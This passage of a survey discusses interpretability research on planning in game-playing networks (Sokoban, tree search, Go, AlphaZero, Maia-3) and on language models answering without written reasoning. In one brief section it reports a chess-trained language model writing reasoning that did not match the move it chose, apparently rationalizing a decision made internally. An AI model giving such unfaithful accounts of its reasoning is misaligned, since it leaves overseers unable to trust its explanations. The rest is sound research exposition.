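The dispute over Leela persists partly because nobody can trace a whole calculation through a chess network. Researchers can trace more of the calculation in networks that play simpler games. The best studied of these games is Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a small grid until each is on a target. The player cannot pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there and the level is lost.

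In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a network on Sokoban levels with four boxes on a 10-by-10 grid. The network had no search procedure, no model of the rules and no component designed for planning. It learned by trial and error from rewards for placing boxes and finishing levels.

The network is recurrent, meaning it carries a memory from one step to the next. It keeps lists of numbers for each square of the grid, and convolutional layers update them. Most later work uses a version with three layers, which the network runs through three times before each step the agent takes. Each run is called a tick, and the three ticks add up to nine layers' worth of computation per step.

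After a billion training steps, the network solved 99 percent of new levels. A large convolutional network without memory solved 96 percent, and two networks with built-in planning components solved 84 and 57 percent.

Guez and colleagues judged planning by behavior, and one of their tests was whether the network could use extra time. They made the agent stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, which gave the network more time to compute but no new information. It then solved about 5 percent more of a harder set of levels. A planner would be expected to improve this way, but a network whose memory takes a while to settle might also improve.

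### Reading the plan and changing it

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans inside the network. They count a network as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences and acts on them. They guessed that the network would store, for each square, the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each has five possible values, the four directions and "never".

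A linear probe predicts each fact from the 32 numbers that one layer holds for a square, so it needs only 160 parameters. It did far better than the same kind of probe applied to the board itself. Its predictions, drawn as arrows on the grid, usually form connected routes from boxes to targets.

The routes also change as the network computes. In one level, the arrows first mark a route that takes a box down a corridor to a nearby target, where it would block the agent's path. Within a few ticks, they switch to a longer route that works. When the agent had to wait five steps, the probes' predictions of its later behavior improved over the 15 extra ticks. The researchers built the levels in the individual examples for clarity, so these examples illustrate that the network evaluates routes more than they prove it.

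The interventions provide stronger evidence. Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one, then steered the network by adding the probe's directions to its activations on chosen squares. They added the "never" direction along the short route and a single arrow direction at the start of the long one. An intervention succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route.

| Edit to the last layer | Probe's directions | Random directions of similar size |
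|---|---|---|
| Agent's route | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The result for boxes is clearer, because random edits redirected the agent fairly often in the other experiment. In both cases, the agent worked out the rest of the long route without further arrows, which suggests that the edit changed its plan and not just its next step. Jenner and colleagues had no comparable result for Leela.

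Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own copy of the network and tested similar probes on much harder levels. The box probe predicted more than 90 percent of pushes 50 steps before they happened. To change the plan, they moved the activations h only as far as necessary to raise the probe's score for a direction p to a chosen level α:

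new h = h + max(0, α − h · p) × p / ‖p‖²

On about 24,000 test cases, editing one square redirected a box 49.3 percent of the time. The figure rose to 82.5 percent when success in any of the three alternative directions counted, since some directions would have ruined the level and the network tended not to follow them. Edits to the agent's own direction worked only 7.1 percent of the time. This is compatible with the 98.8 percent because Bush and colleagues edited several squares in levels with a ready-made second route. The network seems to plan mainly the boxes' movements and fit the agent's walking around them.

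### Pacing to gain time

In the copy by Taufeeque and colleagues, six steps of waiting raised the success rate on medium-difficulty levels by 4.7 percent, though the benefit shrank slightly beyond 16 steps. (Their later paper gives ten steps for the same gain.) In the levels that the network solved only with extra time, waiting prevented a greedy mistake: without it, the network pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early.

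The agent also sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, which gives it more time to plan. It loses 0.1 points per step, so a four-step circle loses 0.4 points, which is little compared with the 10 points for finishing a level.

Most circles start within the first five steps, when the plan is least complete. The researchers measured the plan's quality with an F1 score, which penalizes both missed and false predictions and is 100 percent for a perfect probe. The score was 51 percent at the start of a circle and 68 percent at comparable moments elsewhere. After a circle began, the score rose about 60 percent faster than usual.

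Two interventions make it unlikely that the circles were accidental. Forcing the agent to wait for six steps removed about three-quarters of the early circles. When the researchers replaced a circle with the same number of waiting steps, the agent followed its original path for at least 30 steps in at least 60 percent of levels. The circles therefore mostly served to pass time. But a probe trained to detect whether the agent was in a circle did poorly, so the network may not represent that it is stalling.

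### How paths grow, stop and compete

A plan that improves with time could come from search or from gradual repair of a single plan. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues favored repair, with low confidence, because they found no values assigned to competing plans. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues then traced much of the mechanism in the network's weights.

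Each of the three layers has 32 channels, and each channel is a grid with one number per square. The researchers inspected all 96 channels and found 59 that hold paths. For example, a high value in a "box right" channel means the agent will push a box to the right from that square. When they erased what these 59 channels had carried over from the previous step, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6 percent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 percent, while doing it to a random 37 of the path channels reduced it by 41.3 percent.

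Suppose that a box has to go two squares right and two squares down to reach its target, and that both orders are possible. The network handles the choice roughly as follows:

1. Its first layers mark short path segments next to the box and the target.
2. Convolutional weights extend each segment by a square at a time, forward from the box and backward from the target. The weights for going straight are larger than those for turning, so paths turn mainly when they have to.
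3. Walls, targets and other boundaries contribute negative values, which stop the extension.
4. If a path runs into a wall, the same weights carry the negative value back along it. The path fades and another can take its place.
5. Where two directions compete for one square, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins.

The researchers tested the last two steps by altering the network. In one large level, a path growing back from the target turned a corner and hit a wall. When they made the negative values there positive, the path didn't fade, and the network planned to push the box straight through the wall. Across 512 levels, the same change kept the path from fading in 85.1 percent of cases in channels for distant moves and 48.9 percent in channels for imminent ones. In a level with two equally good routes, removing the weights through which "right" and "down" suppress each other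 left both routes active.

The separate channels for distant moves solve a problem that could also arise in chess. Two boxes may have to cross the same square in different directions at different times. The network keeps the later push in a long-term channel, where the earlier push can't suppress it, and moves it to a short-term channel once the first box has passed.

This meets the definition of internal search, since the network represents competing lines and selects among them. But it doesn't select by comparing their results. The researchers set up a level with routes of 13 and 7 squares and started the network with both routes already represented to within two squares of the target. It chose the longer one. When the longer route had three squares left and the shorter one had two, it chose the shorter one. The network normally chooses short routes because they connect first, and it doesn't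 appear to store their length.

Taufeeque and colleagues also present the network as an example of the learned optimizer that *Risks from Learned Optimization* warned about. They treat its path activations as its internal measure of value. The network forms and chooses plans toward the targets. It is less clear whether it represents an objective, which Jenner thinks the definition requires, because its preference for short routes comes from how fast paths spread.

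The researchers couldn't interpret 21 of the channels or explain how the network decides when to switch between boxes. Moving the agent by one square sometimes changes the chosen plan for no apparent reason. They did find the same main mechanisms in four other copies of the network.

### Finding a path through a tree

A Sokoban network can work on a plan over many steps, but a transformer like Leela has to finish in one forward pass. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) studied a small transformer under the same restriction, with six layers, one attention head per layer and 1.2 million parameters.

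The network's task is to find the path from the root of a tree to a given endpoint. Each tree has 16 numbered nodes, and the network receives the connections in shuffled order, followed by the endpoint and the root. It then outputs the path one node at a time, with one forward pass per node. After training on 150,000 trees, it found the whole path in 99.7 percent of 15,000 new ones.

The hard part is choosing a branch. Suppose that the root, node 1, leads to nodes 4 and 9, that 4 leads to 7, and that 7 leads to the goal, 12. Nothing at node 1 indicates whether 4 or 9 leads to the goal. Working backward avoids the choice because every node has only one parent. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) also argues that finding the path from root to goal in this task requires first finding the path from goal to root.

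The transformer learned this method. Its first layer records each node's parent, and each later layer can climb one level:

- Layer 2 starts from the goal, 12, and finds its parent, 7.
- Layer 3 finds the parent of 7, which is 4.
- Layer 4 finds the parent of 4, which is the root, so the next node must be 4.

To test this, Brinkmann and colleagues replaced an attention head's output with its output on a different tree that had the same node at the relevant height above the goal. If the head's output encodes only that node, the swap should not reduce performance. The network kept nearly all of its performance on paths of up to five connections, the most that layers 2 to 6 can trace upward from the goal.

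The network has two other methods for longer paths. In the first, it climbs from several other nodes at the same time, stores these partial paths at positions in the input that it no longer needs, and joins them together. Disrupting the stored partial paths had no effect on paths of up to four connections and a large effect on those longer than five. The second is a heuristic that raises the probability of next nodes that aren't dead ends. It helps when a path is too long for the exact method to finish in the available layers.

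One small network can therefore combine a real algorithm with a heuristic, and how much it uses each depends on the length of the problem. Leela may likewise lie somewhere between pattern recognition and a general algorithm, as Jenner guesses. However, the traced examples all listed their connections in order from the endpoints up to the root, so the network may work somewhat differently on the shuffled lists used in training.

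### Reading ladders in Go

Go is much closer to chess in difficulty. A player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. In a ladder, the attacker leaves the group only one such point, the defender extends the group to escape, and the attacker blocks again. This repeats, forming a staircase of stones across the board, until the group reaches the edge and is captured. A defending stone in the right place, called a ladder breaker, lets the group escape. The sequence can last for dozens of plies, so judging it correctly seems to require look-ahead.

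Haoxing Du's *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* (2023) examined how Leela Zero, an open-source Go program modeled on AlphaGo Zero, recognizes ladder breakers. Leela Zero's largest network has 47 million parameters in 40 convolutional blocks, and it learned to predict the results of Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS). Du analyzed the network without the search.

A small part of the network was responsible for evaluating ladders, and a single channel was by far the most important. That channel appears about as early in the network as it could, because convolutions need several layers to combine information from distant points on the board.

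The finding shows what the judgment depends on, but it doesn't establish that the network represents the future stones. A person can check a ladder by looking along its diagonal for a stone in the way, and the channel could be using a similar shortcut, like the imaginary square in the pawn endgame.

An expert Go player commenting on *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* doubted that such networks learn general algorithms. They pointed to positions in which Leela Zero fails to detect that a large group is one move from capture, and described the network's counting as "heuristics on top of heuristics". Those failures involve large groups, not ladders, but they show that a network can play reliably in common positions with an incomplete method.

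### How the games compare with chess

The table compares Leela, without search, with the other three networks.

| | Does it represent future states? | Do they affect the move? | Does it compare alternatives? | Does more computation help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leela (chess) | Yes, clearly at ply 3 and weakly by ply 7 in selected puzzles | Yes, in many of those puzzles | It represents two lines, but a comparison is unproven | A forward pass can't be extended; search outside the network helps greatly |
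| Sokoban network | Yes, up to about 50 steps ahead | Yes, and edits can produce a different plan | Yes, by which path is stronger and not by its result | Yes, about 5 percent on harder levels |
| Tree transformer | Yes, the nodes between goal and root | Yes | Hardly, since there is only one way up | Not tested; its depth is fixed |
| Leela Zero (Go) | Unclear; it detects ladder breakers | Yes, for its judgment of ladders | Not tested | Not tested inside the network |

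Recurrence explains most of the results in the last column. Taufeeque and colleagues also trained a convolutional network without memory on the same Sokoban levels. Waiting can't help this network because it computes its plan from scratch at every step. It solved 59.4 percent of medium-difficulty levels, while the recurrent network solved 76.6 percent.

A network can also form a long plan without memory. A probe on the network without memory reached an F1 score of 84.5 percent for future pushes and predicted about 80 percent of them 50 steps ahead. That network's plan improved from layer to layer instead of from step to step. Memory alone doesn't guarantee a gain from waiting, since Guez and colleagues found none in a simpler recurrent network that didn't keep its memory arranged by square.

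The length and clarity of the Sokoban plans have more to do with the game. A push moves a box by one square, so a small set of weights that links neighboring squares can represent its effect, whereas one chess move can open a line across the whole board. Sokoban also has no opponent, so a plan stays valid until the agent changes it, while a chess plan depends on replies that the player doesn't control. Fifty steps in Sokoban involve far fewer decisions than 50 plies in chess, because in many of those steps the agent is only walking or pushing a box straight ahead.

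The tree task is simpler still. Each node has only one parent, so the transformer never has to choose between paths as it moves up the tree. A chess network working backward from a possible checkmate would find many positions that could lead to it, most of them unreachable from the current position.

Like the Sokoban network without memory, Leela has to build any plan it uses in a single pass. That network still represents pushes 50 steps ahead, so a lack of memory alone probably doesn't explain why Leela's detectable look-ahead fades at around seven plies. The difficulty of chess, and of predicting an opponent's replies, is a more likely cause.

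## How does searchless play compare with human chess intuition?

Strong human players also have to predict an opponent's replies, and they do it in two ways. One or two moves come to mind as soon as they see the position. They may then calculate by imagining each move, the likely reply and what follows. The usual analogy compares a network's policy output to the moves that come to mind immediately, and tree search to calculation.

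A policy network's forward pass resembles a strong player's first impression in some ways. Both are fast, result from extensive training, and narrow about 30 legal moves down to a few. But they may work differently inside. Most of the evidence concerns moves and concepts, which different processes could share.

### Fast and slow thinking

Psychologists explained chess skill in a similar way before neural networks played well. Russek, Acosta‐Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, describe an early theory in which experts store "chunks" in memory. A chunk is a familiar group of pieces, along with typical moves and valuations, which roughly correspond to the outputs of a policy head and a value head. A rival view is that experts search more deeply. Gobet and Waters (2023), in *Searching for answers*, still treat pattern recognition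 versus look-ahead as an important debate about human players, similar to the dispute about Leela.

In *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) based a training method on a distinction from psychology between two kinds of thinking: System 1, which is fast, automatic and unconscious, and System 2, which is slow, conscious and rule-based. In their program, a neural network stands in for System 1 and a tree search for System 2. The network learns to imitate the search, and the improved network then guides the next search. They compare the first step to a person improving their intuition by studying example problems, and the second to using that intuition in later analysis. AlphaZero's training loop, published later the same year, works similarly.

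They tested the method on Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. After training on about 400,000 moves chosen by a Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), the network won 87 of 162 games against that search without searching. When the network guided the search, the combination won 97 percent of games against the search alone. Training on the search's full distribution over moves, instead of just its top choice, made the network about 50 Elo points stronger. This fits the ChessBench researchers' guess about chess.

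Amortized inference, a related idea from cognitive science, means reusing the results of earlier reasoning. In *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning*, Gershman and Goodman (2014) asked 146 people to guess which officers in an army had defected. The participants knew that an officer defects with probability 0.7 if their superior has defected and 0.3 if not. Answering an easier question about a middle-ranking officer was a step toward answering a harder one about the general. Among people who got the easier question first, answers to it weakly predicted answers to the harder one (a correlation of 0.28). The relationship was not significant among people who got the questions in the opposite order. In a second experiment, with 134 people, answering the easier question first also helped people answer the harder one faster.

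Reusing an answer from a minute ago is much simpler than choosing a good move in a new position. Dasgupta, Schulz and colleagues (2019) later proposed something closer to a policy network. In their account, people have a trained model that "learns to infer" from the kinds of questions they usually meet, and their errors depend on that experience. Searchless networks likewise play worse when the pieces start on unfamiliar squares.

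Searchless play is still commonly compared with human intuition. *Learning to Play* (2026) matches System 1 with learning and System 2 with planning, but notes that it isn't known how similar human and artificial thought processes are. The experiments on Leela complicate this match, because T82 represents a move at ply 3 within a single pass, and look-ahead is supposed to belong to System 2. A grandmaster's first impression might also include a reply or two, since being fast doesn't rule that out.

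### Human concepts in a network that never studied human games

If the two kinds of intuition are alike, they might depend on similar concepts. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) looked for human concepts in AlphaZero's network. They left out the search to capture the "intuitive" side of its play. AlphaZero is a good test because it learned only from games against itself, so it can't have copied the concepts from people.

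Some of the concepts were evaluation terms from Stockfish 8, such as mobility, king safety and threats. The researchers wrote another 116 themselves, including tests for forks, pins and pairs of bishops. For each concept they trained linear probes at every layer and at many stages of training:

predicted concept = w · z + b

Here z is the list of 16,384 activations after a layer. Training picks the weights w and the constant b to make the squared error small, with a penalty that pushes most of the weights to zero. The researchers trained each probe on roughly 50,000 to 100,000 positions from human games and tested it on 30,000 others. As controls, they trained the same kind of probe to predict concepts from the raw board, and to predict random numbers instead of a concept.

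Probes predicted many chess concepts better from AlphaZero's activations than from the raw board, so the network computes something related to them. Many became predictable at about the same point early in training, when AlphaZero's choice of moves was also changing quickly. Among the concepts used to predict the network's value estimate, material mattered most early in training, and king safety and mobility became important only later.

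This is good evidence that people and AlphaZero share some chess concepts, but much weaker evidence that they use them in the same way. McGrath and colleagues say that their probes can't show causation. The probes' predictions were also incomplete, and a Stockfish formula for king safety is only a programmer's approximation of what a player means by the term. Because an exposed king loses games no matter who is playing, two very different learners could both come to represent king safety. The researchers also found notable differences between how AlphaZero's openings developed during training and how human openings developed over history.

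### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

AlphaZero's play also contains ideas that strong players tend to miss. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried to teach some of these ideas to four grandmasters: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Three were rated between 2700 and 2800, and the fourth was just below 2700.

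The researchers started with pairs of lines from AlphaZero's search, one that it preferred and one that it rated lower. For each concept they looked for a direction v in the network's activations that separates the two:

minimize ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step of the lines

The activations z⁺ come from the preferred line and z⁻ from the worse one. Minimizing ‖v‖₁, the sum of the absolute values in v, keeps the concept simple. The researchers then discarded most of the directions, keeping only those that an earlier version of AlphaZero could learn from examples and that fit AlphaZero's games better than human ones.

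In one of the resulting puzzles, a grandmaster made the natural move of developing a bishop to e3. AlphaZero instead puts the bishop on g5, tempting Black to chase it away by pushing a pawn to h6, and then retreats to e3. The pawn move slightly weakens Black's king, so a queen sacrifice several moves later works, whereas it would lose if the pawn had not moved.

Each grandmaster first solved puzzles on three or four concepts, usually with four puzzles per concept. They then studied AlphaZero's lines for those puzzles and solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The counts come from the journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025).

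| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | 9 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | 22 |

(Both versions give the last player's gain as 6 points, which would be right for 7 of 16.)

The players improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, but that looks too small. With those counts, the standard error across concepts can't be less than about 0.32. The average gain is therefore at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, which is still decent evidence of an improvement.

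The cause of the gain is harder to establish. No comparison group solved both sets of puzzles without the lesson in between, so some of the gain may come from practice or from an easier second set. The researchers, who call the study a proof of concept, also say the lesson may have primed the players to look for strange moves in general.

The study also isn't a clean test of intuition, because both the concepts and the lessons came from the network combined with its search, so the grandmasters were learning from calculated lines. Still, the kinds of moves they missed are informative. Schut and colleagues think that people's principles, such as bringing the king to safety early, influence which ideas they consider relevant. AlphaZero gives less weight to material than people do and more to space and active pieces, and it switches more readily between the two sides of the board. So even where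 human and AlphaZero concepts overlap, their first candidate moves may differ.

### Predicting what people will play

Leela and AlphaZero learned to play well, but Monroe and colleagues also trained a family of networks, called Maia-3, to play like people. Maia-3 receives the current position, the seven positions before it and both players' ratings, and predicts the next move in one forward pass. The largest version, with 79 million parameters, correctly predicted the human player's move 57.1 percent of the time.

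The test covered 884,049 positions from blitz games on Lichess. It left out each game's first ten moves, which are easy to memorize, and everything after a player first dropped below 30 seconds on the clock. Russek and colleagues cite earlier work in which Stockfish, which uses search, matched human moves 35 to 40 percent of the time, though on other positions.

Players with the same rating often choose different moves in the same position, so the remaining 43 percent isn't necessarily the part of human play that requires calculation. If 60 percent of them choose the most popular move, a predictor that knows only their rating and the position can be right at most 60 percent of the time. The highest possible accuracy across all positions is unknown, so Maia-3 could be close to it or well below it.

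The 57.1 percent match rate also doesn't show that people chose those moves by intuition. In the pawn endgame, one player might count plies and another might use the imaginary square, and both would play the same king move. Maia-3 could learn to predict that move without doing either, because its training, like Leela's, rewards only the output. Many of the matches must also be easy moves, such as recaptures, that almost any method would find.

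Allie, an earlier program that also imitates people, matched 55.7 percent of the moves with its network alone and 55.9 percent with search added. The difference may be small because calculation hardly affects blitz moves, but it may also be small because the network has already learned the typical results of human calculation, or because Allie's search calculates differently from a person.

Maia-3 predicts human moves substantially better when it is given the earlier positions, even though they rarely affect which move is best. Monroe and colleagues suggest that people form plans and reveal weaknesses over several turns. The ChessBench networks do not carry plans from one turn to the next.

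### Does skill mean looking deeper?

Because Maia-3 takes ratings as an input, a researcher can raise its skill and leave every parameter alone. In *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, Litman did this with a version that has eight layers and 16 attention heads in each. At 19 rating settings from 700 to 2500, Litman removed each head in turn and measured how much the raw score of a chosen move changed. The "causal center of mass" is the average layer, weighted by those changes:

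center = Σ (layer × change) / Σ change

For example, suppose that removing a head in layer 2 changes the score by 2 and removing one in layer 5 changes it by 1. The center is (4 + 5)/3, or 3. If the effect of the layer 5 head then grows to 2, the center moves to (4 + 10)/4, or 3.5, even though the effect of the layer 2 head hasn't changed.

Litman found something similar in Maia-3 when studying forks that attack the king and queen together. As the rating increased from 700 to 2500, the center moved deeper at every step, by a total of 0.88 layers for knight forks and 0.52 to 0.55 for pawn, bishop and rook forks. One head in layer 2 kept a roughly constant effect on all of these forks. Two deeper heads became several times more important for knight forks and eventually accounted for about 30 percent of the total effect.

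*Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar trend in people. The study used four-in-a-row on a 4-by-9 board, a simpler game than chess, because the complexity of chess makes it hard to measure how far ahead people plan. It fitted players' choices with a model that evaluates positions by their features, extends a tree from the most promising ones, and eventually stops. The fitted trees became deeper as players gained experience, and people also planned further ahead when they had more time per move. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* uses the model's average fitted setting, which it describes as a search about five deep.

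Litman notes the parallel, but a network layer doesn't correspond to a ply, and a deeper layer need not represent any future move. If deeper layers meant deeper look-ahead, the shift should be larger for longer combinations. Litman checked this by measuring how much further a puzzle's solution shifted than the network's best alternative move. The excess was 0.15 layers for mate in one, 0.10 for mate in two and 0.12 for mate in three, with overlapping margins of error. For sacrifices it was about zero.

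Quiet moves also shifted deeper into the network. So did blunders, by 0.21 to 0.32 layers, even as they became less likely. The shift is therefore partly a general effect of the rating input. The comparison with human learning is also loose because Maia-3 has the same parameters at 700 as at 2500 and is imitating a weaker player, whereas a person rated 700 hasn't yet learned what a person rated 2500 knows.

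### Stopping to think

The clearest difference between a player and a forward pass is that the player can decide how long to think. Russek and colleagues measured how well people do this, using 12.5 million Lichess games. For each position they compared the move Stockfish picks after a search of depth 1 with the best move it finds with a search of depth 15:

benefit of thinking = value of the deep choice − value of the shallow choice

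Both values are winning chances according to the deeper search. In the position where White's rook must guard the back row, a shallow search picks the pawn capture, which allows mate and so has a value of 0. If the pawn advance gives White a 50 percent chance of winning, the benefit of thinking is 0.5. When both searches pick the same move, the benefit is 0.

People spent more time where the benefit was larger, in all 11 time controls. As the benefit went from 0 to 0.4, average thinking time rose by about 6.7 seconds in ten-minute games and about two-thirds of a second in one-minute games. Stronger players adjusted their time more closely to the benefit, though the difference was modest. Players also slowed down in positions where their first choice was probably right but they couldn't have been sure of it.

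Russek and colleagues don't claim to know how players recognize these positions, and Stockfish's two searches are only a stand-in for human thought. Still, a single pass can't produce this pattern because its number of layers is fixed. The Sokoban network, which sometimes walks in circles while its plan improves, comes closer to the human behavior. A chess program could also start a search whenever its policy is split between several moves, but it would then no longer be searchless.

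People and engines also choose moves for somewhat different reasons. Schut and colleagues point out that AlphaZero learned by playing itself and so assumes a strong opponent, while people often make practical choices. A player in a bad position may complicate it in the hope of a mistake, and a player who is winning may simplify to lower the risk of a blunder, even if another move is objectively better. A grandmaster's intuition comes partly from experience of how other people go wrong, which Leela doesn't get from its training games.

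A person can also check an idea and change their mind. In the puzzle where T82 abandons a winning queen sacrifice, its value head rates Black as winning only after the sacrifice has been played. A player who imagined the sacrifice and then reassessed the position might notice the win in the same way. T82 can evaluate the new position only if another program plays the move and runs the network again.

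Reconsidering a move doesn't always help people, though. In the final round of the puzzle study, the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose a different one. Schut and colleagues suspect that the players fell back on strategies they knew better.

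## What do these results say about language models that answer without written reasoning?

A language model runs one forward pass for each token (a word or part of a word) it writes. Writing out intermediate steps therefore lets it do more computation on a problem, and it can use those steps as input for its answer. If it has to answer immediately, it must do all the work inside forward passes with a fixed number of layers, as Leela's network does when it plays without search.

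### Chess learned from text

In September 2023 OpenAI released GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a general language model that could play decent chess by continuing the written record of a game. Carlini (2023) pointed out in *Playing chess with large language models* that until that week, only models designed for games had been good at chess. Mathieu Acher's *Debunking the Chessboard* (2023) estimated the strength of several GPT models from hundreds of games against engines. In *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026) cite Acher's work for GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct's rating of around 1700. They stress that the model outputs only the move, so its strength does not come from written reasoning.

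Most other language models of the time were terrible at chess. In *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now*, Willison (2024) relays the blogger Dynomight's explanation that putting the task into the form of a chat makes the moves much worse. Dynomight got GPT-4o to play better after a lot of work on the prompt. A low score can therefore come from the prompt as well as the model, which is a problem for any test of what a model can do without written reasoning.

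A language model trained only on the moves of chess games can also keep track of the pieces. Adam Karvonen (2024) trained such models and used probes to recover the board from their activations. Inferring the current position from the moves is impressive, but it isn't look-ahead.

Even this representation of the board depends on what is relevant to the next prediction. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, trained a transformer on random games of Othello, in which players take turns placing tiles on an 8-by-8 board. Their probes decoded the state of squares that affect the legal next moves more accurately than that of other squares, though the others were still decodable to some extent. The gap widened in deeper layers.

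### Search written out as text

*Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (Schultz, Adamek and colleagues, 2024) describes MAV, a 2.7-billion-parameter transformer that DeepMind trained only on text about board games. MAV has the architecture of a language model but can't hold a conversation. Given a position, it lists the legal moves with an estimated winning chance for each, and the program plays the one with the highest estimate. During training, the moves were listed in random order to encourage the model to judge each independently.

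The researchers then used MAV to guide a Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS). MAV also tracked the positions and legal moves, so the search didn't need a separate program for the rules of chess.

| Player | Estimated rating |
|---|---|
| ChessBench network | 2926 |
| MAV without search | 2923 |
| MAV with 100 rounds of search | 2988 |
| MAV with 500 rounds | 3131 |
| MAV with 2,000 rounds | 3209 |
| Stockfish at its highest level | 3474 |

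The scale comes from published ratings of Stockfish in fast games. On the scale that Ruoss and colleagues used, the ChessBench network was rated 2299, so MAV is about as strong as that network rather than 600 points stronger. Schultz and colleagues also warn that the figures for MAV with search aren't accurate, because MAV with search would be too slow for the fast games used to set the scale.

Their other method trained MAV further on search trees written as text, including the positions, their values and the result passed back to the root of the tree. The model could then write such a tree itself before choosing a move. It produced a tree of the requested shape in 99.6 percent of 5,980 positions, and it played better when it wrote larger trees.

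In one example, MAV first gives a move to d6 the highest value. It then writes out its three best moves one step further and finds that only a capture on g6 wins.

### Written reasoning that doesn't match the move

A language model that writes out more reasoning doesn't necessarily use that reasoning to reach its answer. Dionisopoulos and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B-Instruct, an ordinary language model with seven billion parameters, on chess. The model first learned to imitate examples. Then, during reinforcement learning, it wrote out its reasoning and received a reward when a chess engine rated its answer as good.

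They compared two main kinds of example for the first stage. "Best Move" examples give a board followed directly by the best move. "Best Line" examples give the best play for both sides over four to six plies, followed by the resulting change in the engine's evaluation. Both led to about the same final strength, but the model trained on single moves often wrote reasoning that had little to do with the move it then chose, while the model trained on lines mostly stayed consistent.

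The researchers suggest that the first model is good at finding moves internally but weak at explaining them, so it may be rationalizing a move it has "already decided". This is plausible, since its moves improved during reinforcement learning without longer reasoning. But the researchers measured consistency by having another language model compare the reasoning with the answer. They didn't edit the reasoning to see whether the move changed, which would directly test whether the reasoning affects the move.

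Examples that imitated a search by describing alpha-beta pruning in full English sentences hurt performance when the researchers added them as the main supplement. A small test model soon predicted 71 percent of the tokens in these examples with near certainty, because most of the tokens belonged to stock phrases. Schultz and colleagues had better results with a compact notation in which nearly every token is a move, a position or a value.

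The final model beat gpt-oss-120b, a much larger open model, on several chess tasks but did poorly in full games against OpenAI's o3. Dionisopoulos and colleagues call o3 the best reasoning model in chess because it won an exhibition in August 2025, where leading models still made illegal moves and simple blunders. As of April 2026, they knew of no language model that had reached competition level through written reasoning. Much stronger general models have come out since the exhibition, so its results are weak evidence of how well the best current models play.

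### Preparing for later words

For a language model, the closest thing to a future chess move is a later word in the text. Probes can often predict upcoming words from a language model's activations. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) describes two possible reasons. In pre-caching, the model computes something now that is useful only later. Under the breadcrumbs hypothesis, it computes what it needs for the next word, and this happens to be useful for later words too.

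To separate them, the researchers changed the training signal. A transformer uses the same parameters at every position in a text, but one can treat each use separately. If ℓ_j is the prediction error at position j, and θ_i stands for the parameters as used at position i, ordinary training adjusts the parameters according to

Σ over i of [ Σ over j ≥ i of ∇ℓ_j with respect to θ_i ]

The terms with j greater than i train the computation at one position to help at a later one. "Myopic" training removes these terms. The model can still read its earlier activations through attention, but it is no longer trained to make them useful at later positions. If it does much worse than an ordinary model, pre-caching must have been important.

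Wu and colleagues first built an artificial task that calls for preparation. The model receives a stream of random numbers and must sometimes output the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers. A two-layer network struggles to do all ten calculations at once but can easily store each result as its number arrives. Ordinary models learned to store the results and had errors below 0.1. Myopic models had errors between 0.97 and 1.26, where 1.26 is the error of a model that always outputs zero.

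The result was very different on ordinary text. With GPT-2's architecture, the average error was 3.28 after normal training and 3.40 after myopic training. The error is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right token, so a difference of 0.12 means about 11 percent less probability for a typical token. A model that couldn't use earlier activations had an error of 5.33. Myopic training therefore kept about 94 percent of the reduction in error that comes from using context, which favors the breadcrumbs explanation.

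The gap grew with model size across the Pythia models, from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. These experiments started from models that were already trained, so the size of the gap might be different after myopic training from scratch.

Rofin and colleagues found a larger gap in very small models trained on children's stories. The loss was 2.53 with normal training and 3.29 with myopic training, a difference that cuts the typical probability of the right token by more than half. Yet probes for parts of speech and sentence structure did about equally well on both models. Preparation seems to matter more for keeping a story coherent than for grammar.

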